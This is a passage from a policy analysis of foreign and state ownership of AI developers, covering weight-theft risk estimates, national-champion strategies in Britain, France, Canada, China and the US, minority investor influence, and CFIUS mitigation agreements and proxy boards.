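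In this illustration, outsiders have a 5 percent chance per year of stealing A's weights and a 1 percent chance of stealing B's, and the fund adds one percentage point to B's annual risk. An ownership rule would remove the risk from the fund, while a security rule would bring A up to B's security standard. The table shows the chance of losing weights over ten years, assuming thefts are independent across years and companies.

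| Policy | A loses its weights | B loses its weights | At least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 40% | 18% | 51% |
| Ownership rule | 40% | 10% | 46% |
| Security rule | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| Both rules | 10% | 10% | 18% |

On these numbers, the security rule reduces risk far more. The ownership rule would do better if the fund added more than 4 percentage points of risk per year, which seems a lot for an investor with one observer and no access to the company's systems. It would also do better if A already had strong security, because B's investor would then be the main risk left to remove.

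The table leaves out influence, which only the ownership rule addresses, and it assumes that security rules work as intended. The two approaches could overlap somewhat, though, because an examiner who inspected B's security could also check which papers the fund's observer received and order the company to withhold the technical ones without making the fund sell.

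## The case for national ownership in countries that depend on foreign AI

Most countries have no frontier developer to protect. They buy access to AI from companies under another government's authority, usually that of the United States, and they worry most about denial, the first of Moran's threats. In June 2026 an American export order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody, and MGX and Singapore's GIC, which owned part of the company, could not prevent it. People who fear another cutoff want a developer that the American government cannot give orders to, rather than shares in an American one.

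Countries that depend on foreign AI had a warning in 2025, when the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never stopped providing services to the court itself.

Officials in several countries have made the case for national ownership. In *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said sovereignty now depends on the ability to "build, adopt, and govern AI on our own terms". Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness warned that the European Union relied on foreign countries for more than 80 percent of its digital products, services and infrastructure. Britain's 2025 AI action plan, by the investor Matt Clifford, called for national champions in frontier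 AI so that the country would make AI as well as buy it.

These statements express two fears. One is that a foreign buyer will take over a promising local company, along with its profits and its most important decisions. The other is that a foreign supplier will stop serving the country. Blocking a takeover deals with the first fear, but it helps with the second only if the local company is good enough to replace the foreign supplier.

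### What Britain gained and lost with DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, when it had a few dozen employees and was known mainly for a program that had taught itself to play Atari games. The founders got Google to promise that it would set up an ethics board and keep their technology out of military use.

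Britain benefited from the sale in some respects. Google kept the laboratory in London and covered its losses. In 2019 alone, DeepMind lost about £477 million, more than its purchase price, and its parent group forgave £1.1 billion in loans. It is hard to name a British investor who would have done the same. The laboratory went on to build AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work.

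But Britain lost any say over how Google used the laboratory. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more legal independence, and Google ended the talks in 2021. Two years later it merged DeepMind with its Californian AI team, and the combined group now builds Google's Gemini models. In 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The sale also affected British patients. A London hospital trust had given DeepMind the records of 1.6 million people for a kidney-injury app, and the privacy regulator found that this had broken the law. In 2018 DeepMind's health team moved into Google, despite earlier assurances that it would stay separate.

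The British government almost certainly could not have stopped the sale of DeepMind, which had hardly any revenue. In 2014 ministers could generally intervene in a merger on national security grounds only if the target had British turnover above £70 million or the merger created or increased a share of at least 25 percent of a market.

The National Security and Investment Act has removed that obstacle, so ministers could now call in a purchase of all of DeepMind for review. It is less clear whether Google would have to notify them first, because the notification rules cover AI for tracking, advanced robotics or cybersecurity, and a program that plays Atari does not obviously qualify. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, complained in *Why Westminster Must Reconsider the UK's New Foreign Investment Review Framework* that the act covered broad sectors, including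 AI, instead of specific risks. The notification rules for AI turned out narrower than the group feared, but the power to call in deals is about as broad.

Ministers would probably have let Google buy DeepMind, because they rarely intervene. In 2025–26 American buyers were involved in 23 percent of the deals that ministers called in, according to RUSI, but the only deal they blocked was a Chinese-backed purchase of assets from Versarien, an advanced materials company. When the government worries about losing access to a technology, it tends to attach conditions. In 2025, for example, it required the buyer of Oxford Nanoscience to keep manufacturing in and supplying from Britain. A similar order for DeepMind would have required Google to keep the research in London, which it did anyway.

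### Britain under Burnham

That prediction assumes ministers will keep behaving as they have. Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026, and his government emphasizes sovereignty more. Dan Spacie, who wrote the RUSI commentary, thinks it is uncertain which capabilities that government will decide Britain has to control.

Starmer's government had been divided over foreign investment. Its security strategy called China a persistent challenge, and concern about dependence on American technology grew after President Trump's re-election. But the Treasury and other economic departments wanted foreign money, including Chinese money, and tried to lower the risk thresholds for some sectors. The share of notified deals that ministers called in barely changed, staying between 4.4 and 4.5 percent in each of the past three years.

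Spacie groups the harms that ministers try to prevent under three headings: disruption or dependency in critical infrastructure, damage to Britain's defense and intelligence capabilities, and transfers that help an adversary. Dependency could expand most. Ministers judge "cases, not countries", as Spacie puts it, so a government that decided reliance on American AI was a dangerous dependency could start attaching conditions to American takeovers without changing the law. A British founder who hopes to sell to an American company can't tell whether the government will do this. Ministers could reduce the uncertainty by saying which AI capabilities they want to keep.

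Burnham also inherited a recent example of public ownership, British Steel, which Starmer's government nationalized in July 2026 using new powers. The company had a Chinese owner, and Beijing complained that the move undermined Chinese investment (Lanktree, 2026, *UK's British Steel nationalization 'undermines' Chinese investment, says Beijing*). Nationalizing an AI developer would be riskier, because its researchers could resign the next day. Britain has so far preferred small investments in AI. In 2025 it set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to back British companies. That would have been enough to buy DeepMind in 2014, but today it would buy less than 0.05 percent of Anthropic.

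### Mistral's foreign shareholders

France still has an independent developer, Mistral AI, which three French researchers founded in Paris in 2023. The French state bank Bpifrance owns shares in it, the armed forces use its models, and President Macron has urged people to download its chatbot.

European politicians have sometimes objected to foreign investment in Mistral. When Microsoft invested only €15 million in February 2024, members of the European Parliament protested because Mistral had just lobbied for lighter AI rules while presenting itself as a European champion. The European Commission said it would look into the deal. Britain's competition authority also reviewed it and decided that the investment did not give Microsoft enough influence to count as a merger.

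Mistral's next big investor, in September 2025, was more welcome. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, and got about 11 percent of the company and a seat on its strategic committee. Supporters of European AI celebrated because ASML is European. The same deal with a fund from outside Europe would have caused alarm.

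Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced in September 2026 that the company had raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion in its latest round, led by Korea's Samsung Electronics. The American investor PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the round. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, describes the fund as the European Commission's. New investors included Luxembourg and funds managed by BlackRock. ASML, Bpifrance, Nvidia and the Californian venture firm Andreessen Horowitz invested again.

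All the buyers in that round got at most about 14 percent of Mistral (3 ÷ 21), so Samsung's new shares alone cannot reach the 25 percent of votes at which France reviews a non-European investor in an unlisted company. The round would also have reduced ASML's stake from 11 percent to about 9.5 percent, before counting the shares ASML bought in it. Boero (2026), in *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?*, asks whether a company with American, Asian and Gulf investors is still French. Mistral's announcement names the investors but gives no percentages or voting rights, so it can't settle the question. But such a mixed group is safer than one foreign shareholder with the same total stake, because no single foreign government could direct it.

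Mistral defines sovereignty as customers' control over their data, their models, the computing capacity they use and the systems they put into production. The definition does not mention shareholders. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, so customers who had downloaded them could keep running them even if an American company bought Mistral. French ownership therefore matters mainly for future models, whose weights a new owner might not publish.

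### Canada buys into Cohere

Canada's government went further than France's and bought a stake directly. On October 29, 2026, Carney announced that it would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto developer that sells AI systems to businesses and governments. *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026) describes the deal as part of Carney's effort to build an alliance of middle powers and depend less on the United States.

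Ottawa's investment in Cohere is part of a round that could reach C$7 billion, according to Potter (2026), in *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere*. Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, gives a valuation of C$36 billion, so the full investment would buy roughly 4.4 percent of the company. Cohere has more than 60 investors, including Nvidia, the investment arm of the Canadian telephone company Bell, and Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl supermarkets. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called it the largest AI company outside the United States and China. However, its valuation is roughly level with Mistral's, and his claim holds only if London-based DeepMind is counted as American.

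Ottawa's 4.4 percent stake is too small to control Cohere by voting, so it relies on conditions. Cohere has to stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there by 2030 and commit at least C$1.7 billion to Canadian computing infrastructure. The government will pay in stages and get regular progress reports, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. Paying in stages is sensible because Ottawa can withhold the next payment if Cohere breaks a promise, but after the last payment it will need another way to enforce the terms.

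The headquarters condition addresses a gap in investment screening law, which lets Ottawa block a foreign takeover on security grounds but does not stop a company from choosing to move abroad.

Even so, Cohere is becoming less Canadian. In September it signed an agreement to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German developer, though the deal still needed regulators' approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). Cohere promised to invest in both countries and adopt governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty (Cohere, 2026). The arrangement could become awkward if the two governments disagree about an export or a military customer, or if each wants the next data center.

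### China's reasons

Chinese President Xi Jinping said in 2016 that foreign control of core technology was the country's greatest hidden danger. In 2018 he added that China could not get such technology by asking, buying or begging. At a Politburo session on AI in April 2025, he called for "independent and controllable" AI hardware and software.

China's trade and data rules show why it wants to keep the technology and data it already has. In 2020 the government added the personalized recommendation technology behind apps such as TikTok to its list of restricted exports, citing national economic security as one reason. The Data Security Law of 2021 applies its strictest controls to data that bears on national security or the lifelines of the economy. The rules on technology exports cover transfers through investment and technical services as well as sales, so moving a team abroad to continue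 its work for a foreign owner can count as an export.

The Commerce Ministry relied on these rules in January 2026, when it said it would check whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with the laws on technology exports and overseas investment. Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, had moved to Singapore. The ministry said it supported lawful international business. The government later ordered the deal unwound. Officials have said less in public about the founders, although the press has reported travel limits on some AI executives. The likely reason for these limits is that founders have know-how that no list of restricted code can cover.

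China does not own most of its leading AI developers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that Beijing instead steers them through model registration, state procurement, access to computing power and informal guidance. According to the essay, formal nationalization is likely only if these tools fail, because taking over a developer could drive away the researchers who made it valuable. It also notes that "self-reliant and controllable" does not simply mean state-owned. A smaller country could copy some of these controls, but only if it has a developer to apply them to.

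### Public stakes in American developers

The United States already has the leading developers and legal authority over them, yet it spent much of 2026 discussing whether the public should own part of these companies. In June President Trump confirmed that officials were considering a plan in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Under the plan OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund that might pay dividends to households. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government take 50 percent of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

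In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that each leading developer give 5 percent of its equity to American sovereign funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). His stated aim is to share the gains from AI. Sebastian Mallaby, a host of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, mentioned other possible motives, including government contracts and the president's friendship. In October, Anthropic committed a 5 percent stake to a "public benefit fund", which may focus on the labor market (The National, *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash*, 2026).

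None of this would do much about the threats Moran identifies. Washington doesn't need shares to stop a developer from denying service or to keep its technology at home. The June letter to Anthropic took effect without them. The Cairo Review concludes from that episode that authority over a model's release now matters more than ownership of the company. A passive public stake would not stop a spy from copying weights, and it would dilute foreign owners only slightly. If OpenAI issued new shares equal to 5 percent of the enlarged company, SoftBank's stake would fall from 13 percent to about 12.4 percent.

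The stakes make more sense as a way to share profits. If a fund sold 5 percent of Anthropic at its value after the first day of trading and paid out the proceeds once, each American household would get roughly $650. But Sanders's 50 percent stake could give the government control and let it outvote any foreign holder. It would also make the government the main beneficiary of companies it has to regulate.

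Washington has bought into other industries for reasons closer to security. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast counted 30 announced federal investments worth $26.7 billion by July 2026. The largest holding is 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, which the government got in return for money that Congress had originally set aside for grants. Intel was struggling, and the money helped to keep an American supplier in business, which does address denial. A gift of OpenAI shares brings OpenAI no money at all, so it can't have that effect. (The government's golden share in U.S. Steel is different again, because it gives a veto over named decisions.)

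If the American government bought stakes in AI developers, it could also strengthen the sovereignty argument for national ownership in other countries. A Canadian ministry already worried about relying on OpenAI would have more reason to worry if that government became a shareholder.

### Can smaller countries pay for a frontier developer?

The main objection to national ownership is cost. Mistral's €3 billion was the largest equity round that any European technology company had raised, but Mistral still trails its American rivals, according to *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* (Kobie, 2026). If Cohere raises the full C$7 billion, its round and Mistral's would together equal about an eighth of what Anthropic raised in May. In 2024 Aleph Alpha, once Germany's hope for a national champion, stopped trying to compete on large models and turned to helping customers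 use AI. It is now merging with a Canadian company.

Some Europeans propose pooling their money. The Scaleup Europe Fund was set up to do this, but its initial target was about €5 billion, less than a tenth of Anthropic's May round. Raising as much as the American developers would require far more public money, or pension funds willing to take much larger risks.

Another answer is to share ownership with allies, as Mistral and Cohere have done. This gives up strictly national ownership but keeps what most governments seem to want, a developer that no single foreign power controls. But it doesn't remove the dependence on American chips. Nvidia is a shareholder in both companies, and the US government decides where Nvidia's best chips may go. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have capped chip sales to Poland and several other EU members. If it had taken effect, even a Polish developer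 with only Polish shareholders would have needed American permission to grow beyond the cap.

The cheapest option is to settle for smaller models, which a government can run on its own machines and which are good enough for much office work, translation and document processing. The model can be foreign. The Cairo Review expects the Fable 5 episode to push some governments toward Chinese models with published weights, because Washington cannot withdraw them. Using such a model protects against a cutoff at very little cost, although the user has to check for hidden flaws and can't count on the developer to publish the next version. Smaller models work less well in cyber defense, where the attacker may be using a frontier model. For tasks like that, a country without a frontier developer still needs access to a foreign one's model, and a long-term supply agreement may be worth more to it than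 a small stake in a national champion.

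## Does a minority stake give access or influence?

An investor with a few percent of an AI developer could serve its own government by voting its shares or sitting on the board, reading confidential papers, threatening to withhold money the developer will need later, or winning favor with the officials who screen foreign investors. In a sensitive business, CFIUS can review a board seat or access to technical details of critical technology, but not an ordinary minority vote or access to financial results. It can review a threat to withhold money only if a contract gives the investor control or a say in important decisions. The law has no test for whether an investor has influenced the U.S. government.

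### Votes and board seats

Investors often have less power over a company than the size of their stake would imply. According to Allocations, court disclosures in early 2025 showed that Google owned roughly 14 percent of Anthropic but had no voting rights, board seat or board observer. The American AI chipmaker Cerebras (2026) planned to sell 30 million shares, about 14 percent of the company, when it went public. Those shares carried less than 1 percent of the votes because earlier shareholders had 20 votes per share.

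Other shareholders can also easily outvote a state fund with a small voting stake. Siddhi notes in *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Sovereign Influence* that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owned a little over 1 percent of Tesla, voted against Elon Musk's proposed $1 trillion pay package. Shareholders approved it in November 2025 with more than 75 percent of the votes. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority put $7.5 billion into Citigroup during the financial crisis and accepted a stake of at most 4.9 percent with no role in management. It lost most of the money and later failed to win compensation in arbitration.

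Research on larger samples is mixed. Dewenter, Han and Malatesta (2010), in *Firm Values and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments*, found signs of monitoring or influence by the fund at slightly more than half of the companies they studied. Kotter and Lel (2011), in *Friends or Foes?*, found no substantial long-term effect on companies' performance or governance, and thought state funds behaved much like passive institutional investors. Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson (2015), in *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount*, compared 1,018 state fund investments in listed companies with similar investments by private investors. Share prices rose less on news of a state fund's investment, and the gap was larger where the fund took a board seat. That suggests a board seat matters more than the shares alone, although traders' fear of political interference would produce the same gap even if no interference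 occurred. None of these studies could detect whether a director passed company documents to a government.

In January 2026, MGX acquired 15 percent of TikTok's American joint venture, which has sensitive user data. An MGX executive sits on the venture's seven-member board. MGX has not announced a board seat at Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI.

### Cerebras and its largest customer

Because the law focuses on votes and board seats, investors have a reason to give them up. Siddhi thinks many state funds refuse board seats to stay below the thresholds for review. G42 tried something similar at Cerebras by giving up its votes.

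G42 was both a shareholder in Cerebras and its main customer. A G42 affiliate bought 1 percent of the company for $40 million in 2021, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025), and G42 later agreed to buy another $335 million of shares. Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025) put that purchase at more than 22 million shares, which works out at about $15 each. Other investors had paid $27.74 a share in 2021, according to Cerebras's 2024 draft prospectus. Technology valuations had fallen in between, which may explain some of the discount, but G42 also had plenty of bargaining power because it provided 87 percent of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024.

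Cerebras and G42 voluntarily notified CFIUS of G42's share purchase, and Cerebras applied in September 2024 to list on the Nasdaq. The companies then changed the deal to give G42 non-voting shares and withdrew their notice because they believed CFIUS had no jurisdiction over such shares, according to NBC Miami's *AI chipmaker Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance, a key step toward IPO*. CP24 (2025) reported in late March 2025 that the review was still holding up the listing, and Cerebras announced CFIUS clearance six days later. CFIUS keeps its reasons confidential, but it may have continued the review because its jurisdiction covers non-voting stakes that come with sensitive technical information, including information the investor gets as a customer.

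Cerebras did not list soon after it was cleared. It withdrew its application to list in October 2025, days after announcing that it had raised $1.1 billion privately, according to Renaissance Capital (2025). It listed on May 14, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Benchmark, Eclipse Reap Billions in Returns From Cerebras IPO* (2026). The review therefore overlapped with only about six months of the nearly twenty-month wait.

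By December 2025, G42 was no longer on Cerebras's list of investors, but it was still a customer. It accounted for 24 percent of Cerebras's revenue in 2025, and an AI university founded by the Abu Dhabi government accounted for another 62 percent, according to Quartr. Their combined 86 percent was almost exactly what G42 alone had provided in early 2024, so Cerebras depended on Abu Dhabi as much as before, even though it had removed G42's votes and then lost it as a shareholder. A customer that large can ask for technical help or a local office without owning shares, and CFIUS has no power over ordinary sales. Cerebras's new contracts with OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business will probably reduce the dependence more than the CFIUS review did.

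### What shareholders can learn

Large investors in a private company usually negotiate the right to regular financial reports, and some get a board observer seat. Most of these rights end when the company lists its shares. According to the 2024 Cerebras draft, for example, the main investors' agreement on electing directors would end at the listing. American disclosure rules also stop a listed company from giving selected shareholders important private information unless they agree to keep it confidential. MGX therefore probably has fewer ways to get private information as a shareholder in Anthropic than it had before November, and fewer than it has at OpenAI, which is still private.

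Shareholders in a Delaware company such as Anthropic keep the right to inspect some corporate records after a listing, including board minutes and papers prepared for directors, if they have a proper purpose. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, and a judge would be unlikely to order a developer to hand over its training methods, but technical detail is still safer if it is kept out of board papers.

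Investors are harder to monitor when they buy in through funds that others manage. ProPublica reported in 2025, based on records from a Delaware lawsuit, that the Chinese company Leo Group had agreed in 2021 to put $50 million into an American fund that was buying SpaceX shares. SpaceX learned of the investment only because Leo had to announce it to its own shareholders. SpaceX objected, and the fund's manager canceled the deal. According to the same records, SpaceX accepted Chinese money as long as it came through offshore vehicles. These reports document Chinese money in SpaceX but no transfer of its technology, and they are part of the background to the review that Senators Warren and Kim requested in February 2026.

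The Pentagon study by Brown and Singh is the best-known attempt to measure Chinese access to start-ups. Using a commercial database of venture deals, they found that 10 to 16 percent of deals had at least one Chinese investor. This method counts a $50 million round with $1 million from a Chinese fund the same as a round that the fund led. The figure also does not show which investors got a board seat or technical papers, or what they did with them. The study was good evidence that Chinese investors had many chances to learn about American technology, but not of how often they took them.

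*Fencing Off Silicon Valley* (Akcigit, Ates, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) came closer to measuring technology flows. The study combined data on patents with data on foreign corporations' investments in American start-ups, and found evidence consistent with knowledge spilling over to the investors. These investors were companies whose own engineers could understand and use what they learned. A state fund run by financiers would have more trouble doing so, unless it had a sister company that built AI. MGX has one, G42, so the study is more relevant to MGX than to Norway's fund. But frontier developers keep their most valuable methods secret instead of patenting them, so patent data would not show whether those methods had leaked.

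### The threat to withhold the next round

In his 2025 memo on Gulf money, Dario Amodei worried that investors who might join later rounds would gain some soft power, making their other requests harder to resist. He planned to find out how much Anthropic could raise without granting any such requests, and to refuse any that investors made.

Anthropic had been stricter in 2024, when it ruled out Saudi buyers for FTX's 8 percent stake in the company, citing national security, according to a CNBC report relayed by The Block. Yet the largest buyer was Abu Dhabi's ATIC Third International Investment Company, which is associated with the state fund Mubadala. It agreed to buy 16 million shares for nearly $500 million, more than half of the $884 million sale described in Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*.

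The sale gave its buyers little formal leverage. CNBC described the shares as non-voting, and the money went to FTX's bankruptcy estate, so Anthropic did not come to depend on it. If Anthropic still saw a security risk in a Saudi purchase, it was probably concerned about the relationship that would follow or how the purchase would look. No public account explains why Abu Dhabi was more acceptable. Fortune (2026) listed no Saudi fund among the state backers in June.

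Hussain Sajwani's Anthropic shares, which FTX once owned, have grown about sixtyfold in value. If ATIC kept all the shares it bought and they grew by the same multiple, they would be worth about $30 billion. Abu Dhabi's total interest in Anthropic may therefore be larger than MGX's reported gain suggests. It is not public whether ATIC kept the shares, sold them or passed them to MGX.

SoftBank has used future funding as leverage over a developer. In March 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure its for-profit business by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October, and the rest of the money followed. OpenAI's management wanted the change anyway, so the condition probably did more to speed up the decision than to force it. Still, a foreign minority investor was able to put pressure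 on how an American developer was organized without needing votes. American investors also set conditions on funding. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

MGX would struggle to put similar pressure on Anthropic today. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion. MGX was also one of more than twenty investors that GIC named in the May round. But Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. If revenue disappointed and share prices fell, a state fund still willing to invest could ask for much more than it can now.

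### The Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial

A foreign investor could also do business with the families of the people who decide whether to screen it. A Senate Banking Democrats' staff report on the Emirates, which relies largely on press investigations, describes such a case. Sheikh Tahnoon's side reportedly agreed in January 2025 to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Trump family entities received at least $187 million up front, and the family of Steve Witkoff, who became the president's Middle East envoy, received at least $31 million. G42's chief executive and its general counsel joined World Liberty's board.

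In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use its digital dollar, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion stake in Binance. The issuer of such a currency keeps the interest on the money that backs it. Bloomberg estimated that a 4 percent yield on $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million.

Most of the ten later decisions that the report lists as favoring the Emirates have nothing to do with investment screening. These include a $1.4 billion arms sale, a preliminary agreement on imports of 500,000 advanced chips, the end of a securities lawsuit against Binance, and a pardon for Binance's founder. Only three directly concern what Emirati investors may own: the Cerebras clearance, the Known Investor pilot and MGX's stake in TikTok. The report is also partisan and stretches some points. For example, it dates the rescission of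 the AI diffusion rule about eighteen months too early.

The White House has said that the president acts in the public interest and that there are no conflicts of interest. Trump told reporters he did not know about the investment and that his sons were handling the business. A World Liberty spokesman told *The Wall Street Journal* that neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in the deal and that it had nothing to do with the chip decisions. People close to Tahnoon have also denied any link.

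The order of events can't settle who is right, because the administration had other reasons to help the Emirates. It wanted Gulf investment and sales for American chipmakers, and it treated Saudi Arabia in much the same way. On the same day in November 2025, Commerce allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 advanced chips each, although no Saudi fund had bought into World Liberty. The comparison is imperfect, since Saudi Arabia had its own financial ties to the president's family. The Cerebras clearance also has an innocent explanation, because G42 had already given up its votes. A list of ten favorable decisions leaves out any unfavorable ones, so it can't show whether the Emirates did unusually well.

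Siddhi mentions an older case with better evidence. China secretly agreed to buy $300 million of Costa Rican bonds in return for Costa Rica breaking off relations with Taiwan. A Costa Rican newspaper went to court and won the release of the documents, which set out the terms. Nobody has produced a similar document about World Liberty.

Singh describes a subtler form of influence, in which officials go easy on an investor without being asked. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund joined Affinity Partners, the firm of Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, in a $55 billion purchase of the video game company Electronic Arts. Affinity was to get only about 5 percent, and at least $2 billion of the $4.8 billion it managed came from the Saudi fund. Singh thinks the Saudis may have included Kushner as protection, because no official would want to oppose a deal involving the president's family. Her prediction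 about officials' incentives is plausible, but she offers no evidence that CFIUS officials went easy on the deal.

Screening law is badly suited to this kind of influence. CFIUS might have been able to review the World Liberty purchase, since a 49 percent stake with two of the buyer's allies on the board might count as control. But the committee would have asked what the buyer could do with a cryptocurrency company, while the fear was about what the buyer could get from the president. The committee's members also work for the president. Other laws don't solve the problem either. The main federal conflict-of-interest statute exempts the president, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution's ban on payments from foreign states covers business income.

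### What would settle the question

Much of the missing evidence is in companies' files. Developers could publish each large investor's rights, including board seats, observers, technical briefings and vetoes, along with any side agreements. Google's funding terms became public because Anthropic had to attach important contracts to its listing documents, but that rule might not cover an agreement with a fund that owns 2 percent. Disclosure would show whether MGX is as passive as its small stake suggests.

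Funds could publicly name the governments that invest in them. CFIUS plans to ask for this information in the Known Investor Program but would keep the answers confidential. Voting records would also help. Since 2024, large investment managers have had to report how they vote on executive pay at American listed companies, and Congress could extend the requirement to votes on directors.

Audits could test whether investors' access leads to leaks. An examiner would compare what a developer sent each investor with what that investor was entitled to see, and check whether any of it reached a sister company such as G42. The case for excluding small shareholders would be much weaker if ten audits at different developers found nothing beyond financial reports, and much stronger if even one found a set of training notes in an observer's files.

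The most useful evidence about influence over the government would be the advice that career officials gave before political appointees made each decision. CFIUS law keeps that advice from the public but allows Congress to receive it in confidence. Investigators could check whether appointees overruled their staff more often for Emirati investors than for comparable investors. Only 18 notices in 2025 involved Emirati investors, so investigators would need several years of cases to see a pattern.

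## Do conditions and forced sales work?

A government that distrusts a foreign investor can allow the investment on conditions or force the investor to sell. The case for conditional approval depends on the conditions working, and on a forced sale working if they fail. Governments have tried both, mostly with companies that do not develop AI, and the results have been very mixed.

### What a mitigation agreement contains

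CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 lists the usual terms of a mitigation agreement. A company may have to withhold certain trade secrets from its foreign owner, keep sensitive data on a separate network, or tell the government before it moves that data. Some agreements restrict conversations between the investor and the company, or require approval before foreign nationals visit. Others guarantee supplies to the government for a set period, which addresses denial, the first of Moran's threats.

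Many agreements also place people inside the company to oversee it. A security officer handles daily compliance and reports breaches. A security director sits on the board and checks that its larger decisions comply with the agreement. Some companies must also hire an outside monitor, who works with them continuously, or an auditor, who checks compliance over a fixed period. Federal agencies can reject the candidates, but the company pays the monitor, which gives the monitor some reason to keep the company happy.

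*Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), a Government Accountability Office report, examined 19 agreements. Of these, 17 required the company to hire people who met set criteria, 16 gave the government a right to inspect, and eight required an outside monitor or auditor. The sample was not representative, so the proportions may differ across all agreements.

If a foreign fund with an observer seat at an AI developer accepted such an agreement, the developer might have to remove training methods and unreleased models from the observer's papers, and its researchers might need the security officer's permission to talk to the fund. Lawyers could write those terms quickly, but it would be much harder to find out whether a researcher had talked to the fund over dinner without permission.

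### Proxy boards in defense companies

The Pentagon has used stricter arrangements for decades, because foreign companies own some of its contractors. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees contractors with access to secrets, matches the arrangement to the owner's power. According to DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, for example, a formal resolution by the contractor's board may be enough if a British investor has 10 percent of the votes and no right to a board seat. If a Danish company owns 25 percent and can name a director, the contractor may need a security control agreement, which puts cleared American directors in charge of protecting secrets.

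A foreign company that controls a contractor can still help run it under a special security agreement. The owner's representatives sit on the board and take part in business decisions alongside outside directors who are Americans with security clearances, but they get no unauthorized access to classified information. BAE Systems, the British arms company, has long run its large American subsidiary under such an agreement.

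A proxy agreement goes further and takes away the owner's votes. Three American citizens with security clearances and no previous ties to the company or its owner cast the votes and sit on the board. They need the owner's consent only for a few drastic steps, such as a merger, a bankruptcy filing or the sale of a substantial part of the assets. The agreement expires after five years. A voting trust works in almost the same way, except that the trustees also hold legal title to the shares.

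Pandya recounts the law professor Andrew Verstein's argument that such arrangements sideline shareholders and fill boards with people who know national security but perhaps not business. That would be a considerable drawback at a frontier developer, whose directors have to judge spending plans worth tens of billions of dollars. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to find out whether the same people serve on several of these boards at once, what they earn, and whether they have enough security experience. She also asked it to compare how CFIUS agreements and the Pentagon's arrangements perform on similar investments. These are good questions, but she did not document any failures in the letter.

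A proxy board makes sense for a foreign fund that wants to buy a whole AI developer. It would add almost no protection for a fund with 2 percent of the shares and no board seat, because other shareholders can already outvote the fund.

The Pentagon may soon apply its system more widely. A rule it proposed in May 2026 would make many contractors that do only unclassified work disclose their beneficial owners and, where necessary, accept conditions, according to Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026). The rule could cover an AI developer that sells the Pentagon an ordinary office assistant. DCSA might then learn about foreign stakes too small to appear in a listing prospectus.

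### Forty inspections for 234 agreements

CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions at the end of 2025, up from about five in 2000. Federal agencies made 40 site visits in 2025, down from 79 in 2024, according to Pillsbury. At the 2025 rate, they would need almost six years to visit every company once. That average is somewhat misleading, because agencies visit the riskiest companies first and also read audit reports and the companies' own disclosures. Still, a company rated low-risk could go a long time without a visit.

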